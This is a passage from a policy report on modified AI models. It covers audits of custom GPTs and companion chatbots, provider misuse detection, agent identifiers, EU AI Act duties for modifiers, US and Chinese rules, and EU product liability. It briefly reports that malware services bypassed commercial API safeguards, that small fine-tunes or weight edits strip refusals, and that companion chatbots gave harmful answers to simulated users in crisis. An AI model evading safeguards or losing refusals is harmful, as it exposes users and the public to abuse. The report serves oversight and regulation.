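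The researchers then sent the same requests to the underlying models. Of the 688 GPTs for which this worked, 382 had given at least one violating answer, and plain GPT-4 gave one to 362 of the same sets of requests. Customization therefore raised the rate only from 52.6% to 55.5%, and most of what the audit measured was the base model's tendency to write an essay or play a romantic partner when asked. The comparison probably understates the builders' part, however, because OpenAI's rule forbids GPTs "dedicated to" romantic companionship. A GPT marketed as a girlfriend breaks that rule in a way that a general chatbot does not by playing a romantic partner once. Some romantic GPTs also advertised outside services, which the base models did not.

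In January 2026, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood collected 6,233 medical GPTs and examined 1,500 of them for *Do No Harm?* (2026). A language model gave each one a risk score based on its public description, and 49.8% exceeded the threshold for non-compliance. The researchers set that threshold with an algorithm that divides any set of scores into two groups, but experts who reviewed borderline cases mostly agreed with it. The rate also depends on what counts as forbidden medical advice. Shen and colleagues had left health advice out of their count because OpenAI's guidance on it was becoming unclear.

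In companion apps, a character can give a harmful answer without breaking any rule in its description. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested two characters on Character.AI, chosen because they were not openly toxic, and classified 35.7% of their responses as harmful.

| Audit | Sample | Basis for the judgement | Violations or harmful responses |
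|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* | 1,000 GPTs | Manual review | 8 (0.8%) |
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 GPTs | Names, descriptions and opening questions | 2,051 (0.27%) |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 GPTs in three fields | Answers to five requests | 459 (58.7%) |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 1,500 medical GPTs | Risk score from public descriptions | 49.8% |
| *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* | 2 characters, 1,586 exchanges | Responses in conversation | 35.7% of responses |

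*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared three Character.AI characters (a bully, a friend and a therapist) and the companion app Replika in conversations with simulated users in crisis. Depending on the user and the chatbot, 30% to 100% of conversations at the "ideation" stage had at least five warning signs of harm, as did 70% to 100% at the "planning" stage. Each combination had only ten trials, so the individual rates are rough. But for two of the simulated users, all four chatbots reached 100% at the planning stage, so a reviewer who trusted the friend or therapist label would have missed the danger.

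User ratings cannot replace testing, since patients often cannot tell that a confident answer is wrong. About 91% of the 6,233 medical GPTs had no ratings, and Ogundoyin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the accuracy of the most popular ones and their use or reviews.

### What a store's owner could do

Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 testing their 782 GPTs. At that rate, testing all 755,297 GPTs in the larger collection would cost about $9,700. An outsider with one paid account, limited to 50 messages every three hours, would need almost 26 years to test them all. OpenAI could lift the limit for its own tests and check the whole store regularly, and each round would cost less than many companies spend on a security audit.

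The flags would still need human review. Suppose the 2,051 misused GPTs were the only ones, and a screen caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The screen would produce about 7,500 false flags, or nearly four for each correct one. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of a British reviewer's time costs about $1.25, so reviewing all of the roughly 9,600 flags for five minutes each would cost around $12,000.

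OpenAI responded very differently to the two groups of researchers. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs in September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone within two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence, and OpenAI replied five days later, directing them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time. Two weeks later, seven GPTs had disappeared. OpenAI may have considered the fraud and malware in the first report more urgent than the homework and romance in the second, but the form alone would have discouraged most people with a long list. Five builders in the larger study also recreated GPTs that OpenAI had removed.

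### How laboratories find abusive deployments

The large laboratories publish reports on misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, highlights an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces. Many such cases involve people using a model directly, but some involve products built on it, such as a network of fake dating apps whose victims would have had no obvious way of knowing which company's model was involved.

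The sellers of Xanthorox, a toolkit for making malware and phishing messages, advertised it as a custom AI that ran on their own servers. In February 2026, Google reported that such services relied on commercial APIs whose safeguards they had bypassed. It found that Xanthorox ran on several companies' products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. An investigator who believed the advertisement would have looked for a new model that did not exist, but the providers could cut off the accounts it used.

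Investigators often combine a provider's logs with evidence from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website with misattributed academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Google has an unusual advantage here because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both Mandiant's cases and activity in Gemini.

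These reports show that providers can find abusive deployments, but not what share of them they find. Anthropic writes that it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Measuring a detection rate would require a test like the one by Egler and colleagues, who knew beforehand which variants were harmful. A provider could ask trusted testers to deploy a few dozen applications that look abusive, some directly and some through a cloud company or an intermediary, and publish how many its monitoring team found.

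### An identifier for each deployed instance

Outsiders who deal with an AI system usually can't access these logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes agent identifiers, which would show a bank, for example, that an AI agent is making a transaction and link the transaction to the agent's user, developer and deployer. An attached "agent card" would hold more information about the agent or its underlying system. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) likewise assigns identifiers to individual instances, such as one chat session, rather than to the whole model.

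Suppose a travel company runs a booking agent on a hosted model. When the agent contacts a hotel, it could present an identifier that leads to the model's name and version, a hash of the agent's instructions, a list of its tools and an emergency contact at the travel company. If the agent mistakenly reserved 500 rooms, the hotel would know whom to call to stop it. An investigator could later ask the company for the instructions and check them against the hash. Because the travel company would attach the identifier itself, the hotel would also need a way to verify it. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests cryptographic methods like those that attest which software a computer is running.

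Existing agent indexes catalog products. The AI Agent Index, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in 2025, describes the developers, components, uses and safety practices of 67 agent systems. Researchers can compile such an index from public information and note what a company doesn't disclose, so they don't need every company's cooperation. But the hotel cannot learn from an index entry which customer's agent made the booking, or what instructions the agent had that day. An identifier could provide these details and link to the index entry for general information.

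A fraudster can leave the identifier off, so banks and hotels would have to refuse agents without one or give them fewer rights. They will do so only if enough honest agents have identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* considers identifiers most worthwhile for systems that could have a large impact, such as those that move money or contact people. Another candidate would be an employer's recruiting tool, which can fall under EU law even if only a prompt was added to the model. A chatbot that only explains a shop's opening hours hardly needs an identifier.

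### Customers' privacy and trade secrets

Patients and bank customers may not want a model provider's staff to read their conversations. Deployers worry about the provider reading their system prompts, because a prompt may contain much of what makes a product valuable and the provider may sell a competing one. Giving a person's agent a permanent identifier would also let businesses follow it from site to site.

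But monitoring can also protect privacy. A custom GPT's actions may send what users type to outside companies. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 actions and found that only 5.8% clearly disclosed what data they collected. Some collected passwords, which OpenAI forbids. Of the 170 medical GPTs with actions, 57% had no accessible privacy policy. Few users could discover this themselves, but the platform has the configuration of every action.

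Providers can avoid part of the conflict by reviewing system prompts before they review conversations. A prompt normally contains no patient data, and a provider needs to check it only when it changes. Conversations are far more numerous, and most flags would again be false, so reviewers would be reading private messages from people who had done nothing wrong. It makes sense to reserve conversation review for deployments where the prompt, a complaint or an unusual pattern of use has already raised suspicion.

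Automated summaries can reduce how many conversations people read. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a model to summarize conversations and group similar ones, so analysts see broad patterns of use instead of individual chats. Such patterns could reveal that an app presented as a homework helper is mostly writing phishing messages, but the method would probably miss a single dangerous user.

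Hashes can protect trade secrets as well. The deployer combines its system prompt with a long random number and publishes only the hash of the two. The hash reveals nothing about the prompt, and competitors can't test guesses against it without the number. After an incident, the deployer gives the prompt and the number to an investigator, who can confirm that the prompt hasn't changed since the deployer published the hash. Short-lived identifiers would similarly stop businesses from tracking an agent, but the issuer must still be able to link them during an investigation.

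When a provider agrees not to store a customer's logs, the contract can require the customer to keep them. A hospital with zero retention could agree to keep logs for a fixed period, record each change to the prompt, and give an independent investigator access after a serious incident. Providers could require customers to identify themselves and declare their use before granting zero retention, and cloud companies and character platforms could accept similar duties for their own customers. This would work for a hospital that wants to find out what went wrong, but a dishonest deployer could delete or falsify its logs. Providers therefore have good reason to refuse zero retention to customers they cannot identify.

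## When modifying a model brings regulatory duties

Most of the records and tests that a modifier could produce are voluntary, but changing a model sometimes brings legal duties. The EU has detailed rules on when this happens. Its 2024 AI Act puts most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers can include companies outside the EU and people who charge nothing. But placing something on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a variant may not be a provider.

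The Act has separate rules for models and for systems, the products built around models. A modifier can become the provider of either. The test for models is mainly how much computing the change took, while the test for systems is mainly what the product is for. Even a change that involves no computing can make the modifier the provider of a system.

### The one-third threshold

The Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission, the EU's executive, addresses this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It considers a modifier to be a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific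 to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's indicator of a significant change is

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

By the rule of six, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens costs about a dollar and takes 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would take a thousand H100 processors a week and cost about $500,000. With a LoRA adapter, which needs about a third less computing per token, the modifier would have to train on 7.5 trillion tokens.

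A modifier may not know how much computing the original training took. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model | Legal threshold | Fallback for modifiers |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

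For the example model, the fallback is about a seventh of the true threshold, and the small run is still almost 70,000 times smaller than the fallback. The fallback will usually be lower than the true threshold, because most models in each class were trained with more computing than the class minimum. A heavy modifier is therefore more likely to count as a provider when the upstream developer keeps its training figures secret.

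### What counts as computing

For most models, the European Commission counts all computing that directly contributes to updating the weights. For models with systemic risk, it also counts other computing, such as that used to generate private training examples. A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten has to count the computing for all 100. It does not have to count safety tests. Estimates may be off by up to 30%.

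Quantization involves no training, so it leaves a redistributor far below the threshold. A modifier who distills a model need not count the computing used to train the teacher. Merging is harder to classify. Averaging two models takes little computing, but the Commission includes the training behind all the combined weights when it calculates a model's cumulative total. It does not explain how this applies to the one-third test. If someone merging two similar models had to count all of the second model's training as a modification of the first, a merge that takes minutes would cross the threshold.

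It can also be unclear who modified a hosted model when a customer fine-tunes it through an API. The Commission decides case by case and considers that control of the weights may be an important factor. The host keeps the weights, so a variant that a customer trained on OpenAI's servers might count as OpenAI's own modification. In the Commission's view, a provider's later changes to its own model do not create a new model, so OpenAI would then have to cover the variant under its existing duties.

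### The duties of a modifier that crosses the threshold

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document its changes for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. These duties cover only the modification, not the original training. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

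If the modifier releases the variant under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights public, it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary but not the documentation or the representative. A licence that allows only research, or that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, does not qualify for the exemption.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the variant has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. An open licence does not remove any of these duties.

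Providers of general-purpose models have had these duties since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Small changes with large effects

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the change weakens its safeguards. Training on the 1,800 harmless examples that weakened Korean refusals in the experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues takes only about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, even at 500 tokens per example and three passes. That is about 600,000 times less than the lower fallback figure. Someone who removes a model's refusals by editing its weights may do no training at all. Very few, if any, of those who published the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face are likely to count as providers under this test.

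The Commission has some room to act on smaller changes, because one third is only an indication and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model. Removing the refusals of a very capable model, for example, might raise its systemic risk with almost no computing. The Commission expressly allows exceptions on both sides of its 10^23 threshold when deciding which models are general-purpose. It gives no such exception for modifiers, although it promises to assess each case individually. A modifier far below one third can be fairly confident that it has no duties as a model provider, but the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

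Lowering the threshold would not by itself get more variants tested for safety. The modifier of the 8-billion-parameter model would have to document any tests and their results, but the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks only for models that have them. The original developer of such a small model does not have that duty either. The model rules therefore do not require anyone to check the refusals of most open-weight models that people fine-tune at home.

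For the most advanced models, the original provider keeps part of the responsibility. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications and should consider them in its own assessment, much as Thinking Machines did before releasing Inkling.

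### The Commission's case for proportionality

The European Commission argues that EU product law has never treated every altered product as new. Under its handbook on product rules, an altered product counts as new only after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. The Commission also wants a test that small companies can apply themselves, and most of them can estimate how much computing power they use. If everyone who publishes a variant on Hugging Face needed a copyright policy and a data summary, the authorities would receive a lot of paperwork about models that hardly anyone uses.

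The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more computing than training a small one. Under a fixed threshold, the same modification could make someone a provider if the model was large but not if it was small.

The relative threshold has an odd result for the largest models, though. If the original took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25. A modifier could spend 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on further training without crossing it, while a company that used the same amount of computing to train a model from scratch would be presumed to have built one with systemic risk. The modification may add dangerous abilities even if, as the Commission could reply, it is a smaller change in proportion to the original.

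The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The proportionality argument is convincing for the duties the Act attaches to ordinary models, because a copyright policy does little to make a hobbyist's variant safer. But the argument is not evidence that small modifications are harmless. Other authors have proposed replacing the computing threshold with a test of risk.

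### Article 25 and high-risk systems

The rules for systems depend on how a system is used. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of the data, document the system, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements.

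Article 25 of the Act sets out when someone else takes over these duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarize the three cases. A company, including a deployer, can become the provider if it

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market,
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk, or
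- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A change counts as a substantial modification if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's assessed purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, but the provider does not have to retest the parts that the change did not affect.

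### A recruiting tool made with a prompt

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, applies these rules to invented but realistic cases. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series it belongs to, though CERRE describes its research as independent.

In one case, a company builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chatbot. The tool sends a prepared prompt, a job description and a batch of CVs through an API and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not trained anything or changed the chatbot's weights, so its change would not count under the one-third test. It still becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has turned a general chatbot into a tool for selecting job applicants.

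The answer is less clear if the company simply gives all its employees access to the chatbot. Staff in the personnel department may use it to summarize CVs or compare candidates' degrees, but still rank the candidates themselves. CERRE raises the same question about university teachers who have a chatbot draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the answers by hand. If such uses counted as high-risk, many ordinary deployers would become providers of high-risk systems. The Act exempts systems that only prepare for a decision, but a company that relies on this exemption has to document why it applies, and the authorities can disagree.

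An agent could also start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a company might connect a general-purpose agent to all its internal systems, and the agent might start sorting applications as part of a larger task. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to this case because the rule assumes that someone chose the new purpose.

CERRE assumes that the original chatbot was not high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, whether it is high-risk depends on how its provider describes it. If the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose. Excluding them only in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot screening job applicants. The chatbot's provider could then have high-risk duties before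 anyone builds a recruiting tool on it.

### Changes to a system that is already high-risk

In another of CERRE's cases, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs and has passed a conformity assessment for that use. The personnel department then uses it to consider employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a function that analyses video recordings. Unless the original assessment anticipated these changes to the system's purpose, data and abilities, they are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider.

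Most real changes are smaller, and CERRE leaves several of them open:

| Change to the retailer's system | Why the answer is uncertain |
|---|---|
| Using it for all advertised jobs | It affects more people, but has no new data or functions |
| Retraining it regularly on the latest twelve months of applications | The data is of the same kind, but performance may shift between demographic groups |
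| Adjusting the scoring and lowering the cut-off in the vendor's own settings | The code and training data stay the same, but the risk may change |
| Replacing the underlying language model with a newer version | The vendor may or may not have covered such updates in its assessment |

Whether a change makes a user a provider often depends on how broadly the vendor defined the system at the start. If the first assessment covers all job roles and regular retraining, users can later apply the system to a new role or retrain it regularly without becoming providers. A broad assessment costs the vendor more but saves its customers from paying for new ones later.

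### A routine update in a hospital

CERRE's hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, each assessed separately. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate when suggesting anaesthetic doses. System C watches for deterioration after the operation and raises the alarm sooner for patients whom A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

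The vendor of System A then retrains its model on a larger and more recent group of patients. The estimates for elderly patients improve, and the vendor had included such updates in its original plan, so this is probably not a substantial modification. But "high-risk" no longer means quite the same thing, and Systems B and C now receive estimates from a different distribution than the one their vendors tested them on. System C may get worse at detecting deterioration even though nobody has modified it.

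Perhaps none of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification, so this part of the Act may not require any new assessment. Only the hospital sees the whole chain. Its vendors could help by telling it which outputs an update changes and by how much, so it can rerun its tests of the connected systems.

### What the original provider owes the new one

A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's system needs information that only the original provider has. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, strengthened the new provider's right to that information. The original provider stops being the provider of the modified system, but it must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing where relevant.

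The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company therefore has two reasons to exclude recruitment from its permitted uses. The exclusion makes its own system less likely to count as high-risk, and it reduces what the company owes to anyone who ignores it. The builder of the recruiting tool would still have all the duties of a provider, but less help in fulfilling them.

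Another rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. It is hard to see how the rule would work for an open-weight model, because a company can download one without its developer knowing. The amended Act allows authorities to fine companies that fail to meet either duty.

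### Which rules apply now

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The first harmonised standard for AI systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The main dates are now:

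| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems for making intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models placed on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as recruitment |
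| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products such as medical devices |

The high-risk duties therefore apply to the builder of the recruiting tool from December 2027 and to the hospital's vendors from August 2028.

For systems already on the market by those dates, the high-risk rules will apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A vendor that starts selling a CV-screening tool in 2027 could keep selling identical copies for years without having to comply. This gives it a reason to put off major updates, including those that would make the tool safer or fairer.

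The Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported that the Commission had promised several sets of guidelines that year, and both subjects are on the Commission's list in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Commission was still preparing the Article 25 guidelines in May 2026, and neither set seems to have appeared by early December. Until they do, companies have to work out uncertain cases themselves.

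So far, public reports of enforcement concern upstream developers. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### The ban on nudification

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban applies regardless of how much computing power a modification took or whether the system is high-risk.

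A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for making such material. It can also break the ban by offering a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for this purpose, so someone who uses a poorly protected image generator to make landscapes doesn't break it.

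The provider of a general image generator is responsible for foreseeable misuse only if the misuse does not require "significant technical modification". The European Parliament and Council did not define this phrase. An adapter that imitates a real person, like those that Hawkins and colleagues counted, takes little money or computing to make, but it gives the model a new ability. If such an adapter counts as a significant modification, the original developer need not guard against it under this rule. Otherwise, developers of open-weight image models may have to make their models harder to adapt in this way, for example by cleaning the training data.

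The ban may also not apply to someone who only publishes an adapter, because it covers AI systems and an adapter file on its own may not be one. Someone who builds the adapter into an app for making such images clearly offers a banned system. Someone who uses it only for personal, non-professional purposes is generally not a deployer under the AI Act, but may be committing a crime under other laws.

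### California, New York and Congress

American laws on the most advanced models cover very few of the people who modify models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes any fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. But a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used or planned to use that much computing power. The run of 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP is about 200 million times below that threshold.

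California requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a substantially modified version of a frontier model, just as they must for a new one. The law sets no computing threshold for what counts as a substantial modification.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by treating a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. This compute threshold was 30% of the bill's main threshold of 10^26 FLOP, close to the proportion the Commission later chose. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

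New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also concerns large developers of frontier models. The version the legislature passed that June would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if training the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A test based only on training compute can miss such models. Before signing the act, the governor agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

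Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a federal testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It defines developers to include anyone who substantially modifies such a system. The bill could therefore cover a small company that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model, depending on how regulators interpreted "substantially".

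### Filing and registration in China

In China, regulatory duties depend on the service offered to the public rather than the amount of training. Under the country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. A hospital that uses a modified model only internally would normally fall outside these measures.

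China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, lets operators register an application with its local office, rather than complete a full filing, if the application directly calls a model someone else has already filed. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing and 105 applications the simpler registration. An app that adds only a system prompt to a filed model seems to qualify for registration. A company that fine-tunes the weights no longer calls the model as filed, so it may need a full filing of its own, even if the fine-tuning took little computing.

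These procedures also produce a lineage record. The regulator requires applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use, which gives users more information than most European or American products do. But the operator declares this number, just as an uploader declares a parent model on Hugging Face, and users cannot tell from it whether the operator has since changed the system prompt or switched to another model.

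## Who is liable when a modified model causes harm

A company that breaks its regulatory duties may have to pay a fine, but that does not compensate people the model has injured. They have to claim damages, and several parties may have handled a modified model before it caused harm.

### Fault, defects and shared debts

Under fault liability, the claimant must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Negligence is the most common form. A clinic that kept using a chatbot after repeated complaints about dangerous answers could be liable on this basis.

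Under strict product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer then has to pay even if it was careful.

When several parties are jointly and severally liable, each owes the injured person the full amount. Suppose two companies are liable for €300,000 in damages and one is bankrupt. The other must pay the full amount, whereas if each owed only half, the injured person would lose €150,000. Whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares, which lawyers call recourse, but bears the loss if the others cannot pay.

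### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets strict liability rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the old rules cover only products launched before that date, so neither set of rules covered products launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 brought those products under the new rules.

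Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whether customers download it or use it over the internet. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, name AI systems as an example. They do not mention models separately, but Hacker and Holweg interpret the rules as covering models too.

Under the Directive, claimants can recover losses from death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional property and data. The Directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, as Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes. It still does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore strictly liable if the agent injures someone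 but not if it loses their money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe, so the words "not medical advice" may not protect a company that sells a chatbot for advising patients.

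A model inside an application is a component. If a defect in the model makes the application defective, the model's developer and the application's builder can both be liable. The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the application's design or from the builder's instructions.

EU countries have to write these rules into national law by 9 December, and not all will be ready. Reed Smith listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and 12 other countries as having drafts. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that Germany, one of the 12, has since passed its law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. At least four of the 27 countries have therefore adopted laws, and others may have done so since Reed Smith's count. Where a country is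 late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as its manufacturer if they then supply or use it commercially. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part the modification did not affect. This is easier to prove for a car with new brakes than for a model whose weights have all changed.

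The Directive takes its definition of a substantial modification from product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. As with high-risk systems under the AI Act, fewer modifiers are therefore responsible if the original developer's assessment foresees a wide range of changes.

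Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should adopt the AI Act's concept of substantial modification, so that a modifier who becomes a provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer. In their view, training on risky data can be substantial even if it takes little computing, while a new system prompt usually is not. If courts instead used the Commission's one-third computing threshold, almost nobody who fine-tunes a model would be strictly liable for the result.

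The original manufacturer's control includes any modification that it carries out, authorises or consents to. If a customer fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's service, OpenAI could hardly argue that the change was outside its control. Liability is less certain for an open-weight model, because an open licence expressly permits modification. If such a licence counted as consent, the developer could be liable for variants made by strangers. That reading seems unlikely, because under the recitals a manufacturer does not consent merely by making it technically possible to add a component or by not prohibiting it, although a licence does go further than that.

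### The exemption for open-source software

Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Publishing it on an open repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market. But supplying software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

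Not all open-weight models qualify. The recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A model whose licence forbids certain uses, or whose developer publishes the weights but not the training code, may not fit that description. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services may be acting commercially.

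If a company builds a hobbyist's free model into a paid product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the model. The company can't recover the loss from the hobbyist under the Directive, so it has a reason to test free components before using them.

### What a claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the company that sells an AI product holds most of the evidence about it. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can therefore order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This can include documents the defendant has to compile from its records. Courts must also protect trade secrets.

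The court presumes that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive presumes that a defect caused the harm if the product is shown to be defective and the harm is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Claimants don't have to explain an AI system's inner workings to qualify for this easier standard. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

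National laws may apply these rules differently. Sweden's interpretation of the presumptions in practice reverses the burden of proof, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The Directive also lets countries remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and Finland's draft leaves it out. Where the defence exists, a company would struggle to use it if fine-tuning made a model stop refusing harmful requests, because Qi and colleagues described that problem in 2023. The defence might be more likely to succeed for a hidden trigger in a purchased variant.

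### One injury and five parties

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model. A hobbyist fine-tunes it on posts from health forums, some of which recommend unsafe doses, and uploads the variant for free. A redistributor compresses the variant and republishes it, also for free. A software company builds the compressed copy into an application that answers patients' questions, and sells the application to clinics. A patient who takes a blood thinner asks her clinic's application about a painkiller. She follows its answer and suffers internal bleeding. Her losses total €300,000.

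| Party | Strict liability under the Directive | Fault liability |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developer | Possible if it supplied the model commercially and the original was already defective | Possible if it concealed a flaw it knew about |
| Hobbyist | None, if the upload was non-commercial and open-source | Possible, for example if the hobbyist recommended the model for dosing without testing it |
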